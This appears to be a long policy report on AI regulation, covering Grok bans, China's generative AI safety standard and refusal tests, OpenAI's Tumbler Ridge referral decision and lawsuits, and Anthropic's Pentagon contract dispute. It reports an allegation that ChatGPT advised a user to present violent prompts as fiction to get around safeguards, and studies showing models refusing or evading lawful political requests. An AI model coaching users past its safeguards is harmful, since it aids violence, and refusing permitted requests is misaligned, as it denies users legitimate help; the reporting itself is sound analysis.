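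Indonesia and Malaysia both blocked Grok around 10 January (ICTbusiness, *UK Opens Probe into X and Grok*), without waiting for an investigation. Indonesia's communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia's regulator had first sent notices to X and xAI, and objected that their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse and did not address the risks in the tool's design.

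Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the companies promised further safeguards. Indonesia restored access conditionally and could block Grok again. The two countries got a response within weeks, while the British and European cases had produced no decision after ten months. But the Malaysian and Indonesian blocks also cut off everyone who used Grok for ordinary purposes. Like X's own location block, they could not stop a user abroad from making a picture of someone in Jakarta.

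### Who chose the safeguards

None of these authorities told X to use a paywall, a clothing filter or a location block. Ofcom does not even order platforms to remove particular posts. DIGIT reports that platforms judge whether content is illegal, while Ofcom judges whether they have taken appropriate steps. Bonta demanded a result and left the method to xAI. China's regulators prescribe filter standards in much more detail.

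Leaving the design to the company lets engineers who know the system change a filter the same day that users find a way around it, whereas a regulation that required one kind of filter might soon be out of date. But the company can then announce a strong-sounding measure that covers only one way of accessing the tool, and outsiders find out only by testing the others. If a government demands that no such image ever appear, no classifier can guarantee compliance.

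The EU's new ban, in force since 2 December, covers systems made for producing such images and also systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. The DSA deals mainly with distribution, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, while the ban applies to creation, so the ban can cover a standalone chatbot of the kind that Ofcom could not investigate. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies do not yet have a final version to design for.

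### App stores

Most people install Grok and X from Apple's or Google's app store, so those companies can enforce a rule that the developer ignores. In January, three Democratic senators asked them to remove both apps until X dealt with the images, but Apple and Google kept the apps available.

Apple and Google did act against smaller developers. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported that month finding 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could make people in photographs appear undressed. Apple removed 28 and Google suspended several. Both stores' rules already banned such apps, but the companies acted against these only after the watchdog found them.

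An app store can remove an app or refuse an update, but it cannot switch off one function inside an app. Removal is proportionate for an app that only undresses people in photos. Removing X, however, would take the app away from millions of people who had never used Grok, and anyone could still open both services in a browser. A store can instead threaten to remove an app unless the developer changes the function. The developer then designs the fix, and the store decides whether it is good enough.

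On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked whether they had assessed the risks of such apps and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal ones. The requests concern nudification apps in general, and the Commission has not announced any finding against the stores.

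## China's legal duties on AI service providers

British and European regulators let X decide how to stop Grok from making illegal images. Chinese regulators also rely on companies to enforce their limits, but give them much less choice in how to do it. They list the content a company must block, and a national standard sets out how to test a model and how many of its answers may fail.

### What a provider must do

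China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including one sold through an API. A company that develops a model without offering it to the mainland public is exempt.

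In the first articles, the agencies said the rules were meant to help generative AI develop in a healthy way under regulation and to safeguard national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. They also promised to give equal weight to development and security.

Article 9 makes a provider responsible for its model's output as the producer of that content. xAI blamed users for the illegal pictures they made with Grok, but that argument would help a Chinese provider much less. Article 4 forbids content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene. It also forbids "harming the nation's image" and undermining social stability.

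A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report it to the authorities. If it discovers that a user is breaking the law, it must take measures such as warning the user, limiting their functions or suspending them, and it must keep the records and report the violation. Article 11 forbids providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or illegally keeping records that identify users, but a provider can only find the users it has to report by monitoring everyone.

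The Interim Measures require providers to have a service agreement with every registered user, but they do not require an identity check. China's real-name rules for online accounts are in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

Before launch, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. The Interim Measures do not define either phrase. They call this step a filing, but *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes it as government approval. Using official statistics, Pan and Xu counted 238 services that completed the process in 2024. By November 2025, the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. These figures do not show how many applicants the CAC rejected.

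A provider that breaks the rules faces penalties under several older laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it.

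### Thirty-one risks and their pass marks

These rules don't define when a model is safe enough to file. In February 2024, TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, filled this gap with a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard based on that document, has been in force since 1 November 2025. Companies that must meet these requirements helped draft them. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud worked on both documents, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and DeepSeek joined them for the second.

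Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from subversion and separatism to pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
- two failures of accuracy or usefulness, which matter for sensitive services such as medical advice

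The 2024 document also warned companies about models that might write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but neither danger is named among the 31 risks.

To test for these risks, a company first builds a list of keywords and three banks of questions. The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company chooses what the other 7,500 cover. It should update the list every week and the question banks every month.

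The main bank has at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out unsafe answers, including at least 50 for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14. Two more banks hold at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question that mentions China.

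The company then draws random samples. These are the minimum sizes and pass marks in the 2025 standard:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
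| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A company must also reject any source of training data, such as a website, if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

A 90 per cent pass mark allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000, but a smaller share may reach users. The test applies to what the model produces before any other software processes it, and the provider can then block some bad answers with a filter.

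Some of these numbers are only recommendations. In 2024, the pass marks were requirements, but the sizes of the lists and banks were recommended, and missing them did not change the overall result. The 2025 standard puts the 90 per cent mark and the 5 per cent limit on bad sources in its main text, and the bank sizes and other pass marks in an annex labelled "for reference". The Standardization Administration of China lists the whole standard as recommended, not mandatory. However, the standard's introduction says that it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably have to convince the CAC in some other way.

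### A filing, worked through

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot. It builds its question banks and asks the model 1,000 questions from them. Its reviewers find at least one listed risk in 130 answers, so only 87 per cent are acceptable and the model fails.

The company trains the model on examples of safe answers and tests it again. This time 93 per cent pass, but the model now refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer (8 per cent), which is over the 5 per cent limit. Only this limit detects excessive refusal. A refusal contains hardly any of the 31 risks, so a model that refused everything would do well on every other test of its answers. After another round of training, the model refuses 12 of the questions it should answer (4 per cent) and 287 of the 300 it should refuse (95.7 per cent), and it passes.

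The company writes all the questions itself, and the standard does not require it to test the model on different questions from the ones it was trained on. A model can also pass by chance. One that would refuse 94 per cent of all the forbidden questions falls short of the required rate, but it would still pass on a random sample of 300 about 28 per cent of the time. With three independent samples, its chance of passing at least once would be above 60 per cent. Neither document limits how often a company may draw a new sample.

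According to the 2024 document, the report that the company then submits gives a result for every provision, with evidence, and an overall conclusion. The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does its own, three people must sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal part.

Under that document, the company could have filed a report after the first test. It would have marked the provision "does not conform", explained why, described what it had done and planned to do, and concluded that it "partially" met the requirements overall. TC260 did not say whether the CAC would accept such a report. The 2025 standard is stricter as written, because missing any expected result, other than a few optional ones, makes the whole item non-compliant.

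The pre-launch test allows some bad answers, but if the company discovers that a user has received one after launch, Article 14 requires it to correct the fault and report it.

The 2024 document required providers to take measures, such as suspending service, when a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers choose the numbers but requires them to announce their choice. Both documents count what the user types, regardless of how the model responds. Under the 2024 document, a history student who rephrased the same forbidden question three times in a row could have had her service suspended without receiving an illegal answer.

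The 2025 standard also covers models that run on a customer's own device, which American providers struggle to control. A phone maker that offers such a model must activate it through an official channel and install a keyword filter, which updates when the phone goes online. The phone must also keep safety logs that it can upload or export. These requirements don't cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

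### Labels on AI-generated content

Since September 2025, Chinese law has also used app stores and social networks to check on AI providers. Under the labelling measures of the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), a provider must mark AI-generated content with a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, which includes the provider's name or code and a number for the content. A separate mandatory standard sets the format of the labels, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

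Social networks and other content platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. They must also warn viewers and give users a way to declare that they used AI, as SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains. Before listing an app, app stores must ask whether it offers generative AI and examine its labelling materials, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025). Apple and Google, by contrast, removed nudification apps only after a watchdog had found them.

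Suppose a user makes a fake video of a flood with an AI app and posts it on a social network. The video app should have labelled the file, the app store should have checked that the app adds labels, and the social network should read the label and warn viewers. If the user removes the metadata before posting, the network has to rely on the user to disclose that the video is AI-generated or on its own detection. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports that the drafters paid considerable attention to how platforms should handle unlabelled uploads. Users can also ask for a copy without the visible label, which the provider may supply, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*.

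According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), enforcement intensified in 2026 partly because of labelling and new rules for particular sectors.

### The 2026 rules on AI companions

The CAC and four other agencies published rules for "human-like" services in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, the official reasons were emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users, which earlier rules did not fully address. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people.

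A provider must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, watch for signs of dependency, and intervene when a user is in extreme distress. According to Latham & Watkins, it must also file a safety assessment with the provincial regulator before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* classes one article as a user identification requirement.

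In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that the draft could bring significant new compliance burdens. Some companies avoided these burdens by withdrawing the affected products. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would switch off their custom agents, including those built by users, by 15 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested over lost chat histories, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026).

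The rules exempt customer service, work assistance, education and research, so the companies apparently removed more than the law required. Doubao mentioned only "product adjustments", but the timing strongly suggests they were connected to the rules. For a company with many products, dropping a feature can be easier than deciding which of a million user-made characters count as companions.

### Measured effects on answers

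The CAC itself provides some evidence that regulation changes Chinese models. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. Pan and Xu quote its public account, which credits companies including 360 with improving their software to block politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. They also counted answers that missed the key facts completely. The rate was about 22 per cent for DeepSeek, but 8.3 per cent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which was within the American models' range of 6 to 10 per cent. One Chinese model described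 Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist, so a reader who had never heard of him could not tell that anything was missing.

Different training data could explain part of the gap. But the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, and the language of the prompt mattered less than whether the model was Chinese or American. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took effect. Pan and Xu caution that its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate, and that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

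In a later experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave each model the same requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the English requests when the activity was in China, 24.0 per cent when it was in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent when it was in an invented place. General caution can't explain the difference, because the models and tasks stayed the same.

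The models also refused 59.7 per cent of requests to help organise people, compared with 32.6 per cent of requests to express an opinion. They even refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. But the models also refused 42 per cent of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone, even though they could tell such requests from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify these requests, three of them correctly recognised 95 per cent as not mobilising anybody.

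In Chinese, the models evaded the question instead of refusing outright 23 per cent of the time, for example by referring the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. The national standard's 5 per cent limit applies to refusals, so a model that evades questions might still pass.

Two other findings suggest that Chinese law is only part of the explanation. American models in the same experiment refused 22.9 per cent of the requests about China and almost none of the others. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that several companies' models were reluctant to criticise restrictive governments, and warned that products built on such models could spread those governments' restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that the Board's researchers were in Australia when they tested the ten models, so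 no local censorship law explained the refusals. American models may have picked up the pattern from training data or from their developers' general caution about politics.

Most users of Chinese models will rarely encounter a political refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked a broad range of social topics from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent of prompts in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese, compared with 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals clustered around subjects such as the persecution of intellectuals in China.

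### Public rules and political censorship

China's system has advantages over informal pressure. The duties and most of the numbers are public, whereas the White House has kept its framework for frontier models private. Named managers sign the assessment. The standard treats excessive refusal as a fault and sets a numerical limit on it, while no American law limits how many harmless requests Fable's filters may block. Providers must also publish their procedures and time limits for handling complaints.

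The published numbers measure compliance with categories that nobody has precisely defined. A company can count with some confidence how often its model produces obscene pictures, but not how often it harms the nation's image, because that depends on what an official will think. The standard does not require a company to publish the keywords or test questions that define this category in practice, so they can stay secret.

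The penalties push companies towards blocking too much. A provider that lets a forbidden answer through may have to report itself and could lose its service, but it usually loses nothing by refusing a lawful question. The 5 per cent limit should correct this, but the company writes the questions and can choose easy ones, such as questions about rivers and festivals. Under the standard, a model should refuse only questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously seek illegal content. Many of the requests that Liu and colleagues wrote, such as those for help with a lawful petition, seem to be ones the model should answer.

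Better filters would reduce these mistakes, but the main objection would remain because the law requires much of the political blocking. Even a perfectly accurate filter would withhold facts about Liu Xiaobo if officials considered them a threat to stability. Liu and colleagues add that the government also loses information, because officials have traditionally tolerated some criticism to learn about corruption and failed policies.

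A user who thinks a refusal was wrong can complain to the provider. The Interim Measures also give users a right to complain to the authorities about services that break the rules, but this right fits a user who saw illegal content better than one who was refused a lawful answer. The regulator that would hear the complaint also told the provider to block the content. The Measures do not entitle a suspended user to reasons or an independent review.

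Formally, all these duties apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. But restrictions trained into an open-weight model remain in every downloaded copy. A Portuguese company that builds a news app on a Chinese model could pass on restrictions that no Portuguese law requires, and its readers might not know which model the app uses.

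## When a platform bans a user but does not tell the police

Chinese providers must report users they find breaking the law. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had been describing gun violence, and the company had to decide for itself whether to report her. It closed her account and did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, then 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

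OpenAI dealt with a breach of its usage policy by closing the account, but any danger the user posed outside ChatGPT was a matter for the police, who can visit a house or remove a gun.

### Two thresholds for one account

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether OpenAI should refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that it required for a referral at the time.

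The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes an OpenAI statement with a slightly different threshold, a "credible or imminent plan" for serious physical harm. Under that wording, a believable plan is enough even without a date. With "and" instead of "or", the plan must also be imminent, and an attack more than seven months away is hardly imminent. The reviewers could have applied the stricter wording correctly and still not reported her, in which case the fault was more in the threshold than in how carefully they read the chats.

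According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, the Wall Street Journal found that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to notify the police. The plaintiffs now suing OpenAI blame its leaders. A complaint by one victim's husband alleges that OpenAI's investigations team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the company rejected the recommendation twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation. OpenAI denies that motive and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. No court has ruled on these claims.

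The ban also failed to keep her off the platform, because she opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. Unlike the ban, which applied to one account, a police report would have been about the shooter herself.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack. Canadian ministers met company representatives in Ottawa on February 24 and later called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. In the letter two days later, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds.

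She also said that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals. It can now refer users who pose a risk of imminent violence even if they never discuss a target, a means or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June.

OpenAI had started this work several months before the letter, so it may already have loosened its criteria before the shooting. O'Leary did not say whether anyone had reviewed the accounts that OpenAI banned under the old criteria. That would be an obvious first step for a company that lowers its threshold, since it has already identified many of its most worrying users.

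In the spring, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. In October, the company announced further limits on the product. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even if they show no violent intent, and that it may end conversations that fixate on violence. Ending a conversation stops ChatGPT from making things worse, but leaves OpenAI with less evidence if it later has to decide whether the user is dangerous.

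### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

By September, victims, witnesses and relatives had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit in San Francisco on September 21. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026)). Such an order would in effect let a judge set part of OpenAI's policy on referring users to police.

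OpenAI first argued that the victims' cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It has since also asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the law did not require it to warn anyone. The court will hear that motion on February 11, 2027.

American law usually does not require people to protect others from a third party. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could identify. Campus police briefly detained the patient and let him go, nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that such a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI argues that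 it has no such "special duty", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It adds that more than 10,000 of the messages never mentioned the school or any plaintiff, so even a therapist's duty might not have applied, because that duty depends on an identifiable victim.

The comparison with a therapist favours OpenAI in some ways, because a therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge a threat, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. But when the company made its decision, its employees were reviewing one account and considering whether to tell the police.

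The plaintiffs also make an argument that does not depend on *Tarasoff*. They allege that ChatGPT discussed firearms and planning an attack, and that it advised the shooter to present violent prompts as fiction to get around the safeguards. If so, OpenAI did more than fail to warn of a danger, because its own product added to it. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

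Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, noted in September that no court had imposed a duty on an AI company to warn the police. The Tumbler Ridge cases may not produce the first ruling, since Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a similar suit in Florida over a 2025 university shooting. There, too, OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn.

A ruling against OpenAI based only on what its reviewers knew could discourage companies from reviewing violent conversations. Like Prodigy in 1995, OpenAI would be liable because it had reviewed them, and a rival that never did so would be safer in court.

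The public will see more of the evidence than OpenAI wanted. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a request to keep all the conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of guidance on making weapons. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's continuing investigation, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

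### Reporting what a company finds

Lawmakers who want companies to report dangerous users can copy one of several existing rules. For example, a US law discussed in the section on cloud companies requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but does not require them to search for it (18 U.S.C. § 2258A). Companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which reviews them and passes them to the police.

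Under this duty, OpenAI sent the center 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. But the rule would be harder to apply to planned violence, because a conversation about a shooting is usually legal and the reviewer has to predict what its author will do. With an abuse image, the reviewer already knows that someone has committed a crime, since the image itself is illegal.

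Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The rule covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen. This threshold is much lower than the one OpenAI used in 2025, because suspicion is enough and the crime does not have to be imminent. Like the American law on abuse material, the Act does not impose a general duty to monitor.

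Article 18 covers hosting services, meaning companies that store information at a user's request, such as social networks and file storage. It is less clear that a chatbot qualifies, because ChatGPT stores users' conversations but also writes the replies in them. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* under the same Act covers ChatGPT, so the company accepts some duties under the Act, though Article 18 may not be among them. Article 18 also requires companies to notify the EU country concerned, so it would probably not have led to a report about a Canadian who threatened people in Canada.

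The third option is to permit disclosure without requiring it. The American Stored Communications Act generally forbids certain services to reveal the contents of users' messages. But a provider may disclose them to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI (2025) has a similar exception in its policy on government requests. The company received only ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one.

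OpenAI's old requirement that a threat be imminent fits the Act's emergency exception fairly well. A company that wants to report slower-moving threats may need a different legal basis, such as the user's consent to its privacy policy. The Act also defines "governmental entity" as an American one, so reporting directly to the RCMP is more awkward than reporting to the FBI. These restrictions would not apply if the Act does not cover chatbots, and Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that it covers ChatGPT.

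### Why a duty to search is different

None of these rules requires a company to look for dangerous users, and in the United States the Constitution gives a reason for caution. As the section on cloud companies explained, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and its agents, but not searches a company makes for its own purposes. To decide whether a company acted as the government's agent, courts commonly ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company was trying to help the police or had its own reasons.

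Suppose Congress required AI companies to scan every conversation for planned violence. The scan flags a man in Ohio, and the police go to his home and find a rifle and a map of a school. At his trial, his lawyer argues that the statute forced the company to search his conversations without a warrant or any earlier reason to suspect him. If the judge agrees, the court could exclude the chats, and perhaps the rifle and the map too, because the chats led the police to them. Courts sometimes admit evidence that the police gathered in reasonable reliance on a statute, but that would help the prosecution only until a court struck the statute down.

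Prosecutors could reply that OpenAI was already scanning conversations for its own reasons before Congress passed the statute. But that reply would be weaker the more closely the statute specified what to scan for.

The government can also make a company its agent without ordering it to act. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed railways to test certain employees for alcohol and drugs but did not require the tests. The Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests, made clear that it wanted them and claimed a right to the results. A government request, such as an official pressing a provider to scan for threats and pass on what it finds, could therefore raise the same problem as a statute requiring the scans.

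A search by a government agent can still be lawful if it is reasonable. The Court upheld the railway tests because they served safety rather than ordinary policing. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it rejected a public hospital's practice of testing pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and giving positive results to the police. A compulsory scan of AI conversations could resemble either case. It would aim to prevent deaths, but by sending reports to the police, and many users would have come to the chatbot for help, as the patients came to the hospital.

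This problem mostly concerns trials. If OpenAI had reported the Tumbler Ridge user in June 2025, it would have been passing on information it had found for its own purposes. And a police visit might have been useful even if no court would have admitted the chats as evidence.

### How low the threshold should be

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many accounts its reviewers considered, how many referrals the police followed up or how many of the referred users turned out to be dangerous, so outsiders cannot judge whether 200 is far too many or far too few. OpenAI plans to begin publishing regular reports in early 2027.

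A lower threshold for reporting users gives the police more time. In this case, it would have given them more than seven months, although nobody can know what they would have done. In *Tarasoff*, the police received a warning and questioned the right man, but released him.

It also means more false reports, because people who will commit an attack are as rare among users as attackers were in the earlier cybersecurity example. A false report is worse for the user than a refused request. Police might question a novelist at home about a plot, and an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can get that person hurt. Reviewers could give fiction the benefit of the doubt, but the shooter allegedly learned to present her prompts as fiction. Too many weak reports could also cause police to miss the serious ones.

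Reporting users to the police may stop people from asking for help, and this harm is the hardest to measure. A teenager with violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before telling any adult, and ChatGPT can at least suggest a doctor. If she expects it to call the police, she may say nothing. A dissenting judge raised the same objection in *Tarasoff*, fearing that patients would avoid therapy. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI has given privacy as a reason not to refer users to the police automatically when they talk of harming themselves. But one person may be a danger both to herself and to others, so reviewers cannot always separate the policy on self-harm from the policy on threats to others.

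One case offers limited evidence of how easily such users leave. In a court filing as a defendant, OpenAI says the Tumbler Ridge shooter complained about the newer ChatGPT after a run of cautious answers and wrote that she would use another AI model. It says her use then fell by more than 90 per cent. She was reacting to the answers, not to a fear of the police. Still, a company that reports users more readily than its rivals may send some of the people it worries about to a service that reports nobody.

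Dropping the requirement that a threat be imminent seems better justified than lowering the standard of credibility. People seldom type the date of an attack, so a rule that requires one will miss many of the threats it is meant to catch. Requiring a credible threat, as judged by someone with clinical training, protects most novelists and frightened teenagers from being reported. The reviewer could then send the police only the messages that support the concern and keep the rest of the account private.

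A threshold for reporting users to the police that is sensible in Canada could be dangerous elsewhere. ChatGPT has users in countries where the police treat peaceful protest as a threat to public safety. If the law there required companies to report every suspicion to the local police, they would have to report peaceful protesters too, unless the law let them refuse when a report would endanger the user.

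## A company's contract limits on military use

In the earlier cases, governments wanted companies to restrict their users. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was itself the user, and it wanted Anthropic to remove two restrictions from their contract. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Two courts have since reached opposite results.

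### The two limits

The fullest public record of such limits is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The military used special models called Claude Gov, under a looser usage policy than the public one. This looser policy allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

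In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. Meanwhile, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded drafts by email with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

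The two sides' stated aims were close. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But Amodei was worried about legal surveillance, and argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

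American law often allows an agency to buy location records from a data broker without a warrant. If an analyst needs a day to turn one person's records into a profile, a million profiles would take about 4,000 analysts a full year. If a model can write each profile for ten cents, a million would cost $100,000. The law is the same in both cases, but the model removes the expense that once protected most people from being profiled.

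Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for them yet, and a mistake could kill people.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Treating Claude as important enough to compel its supply is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use.

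Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

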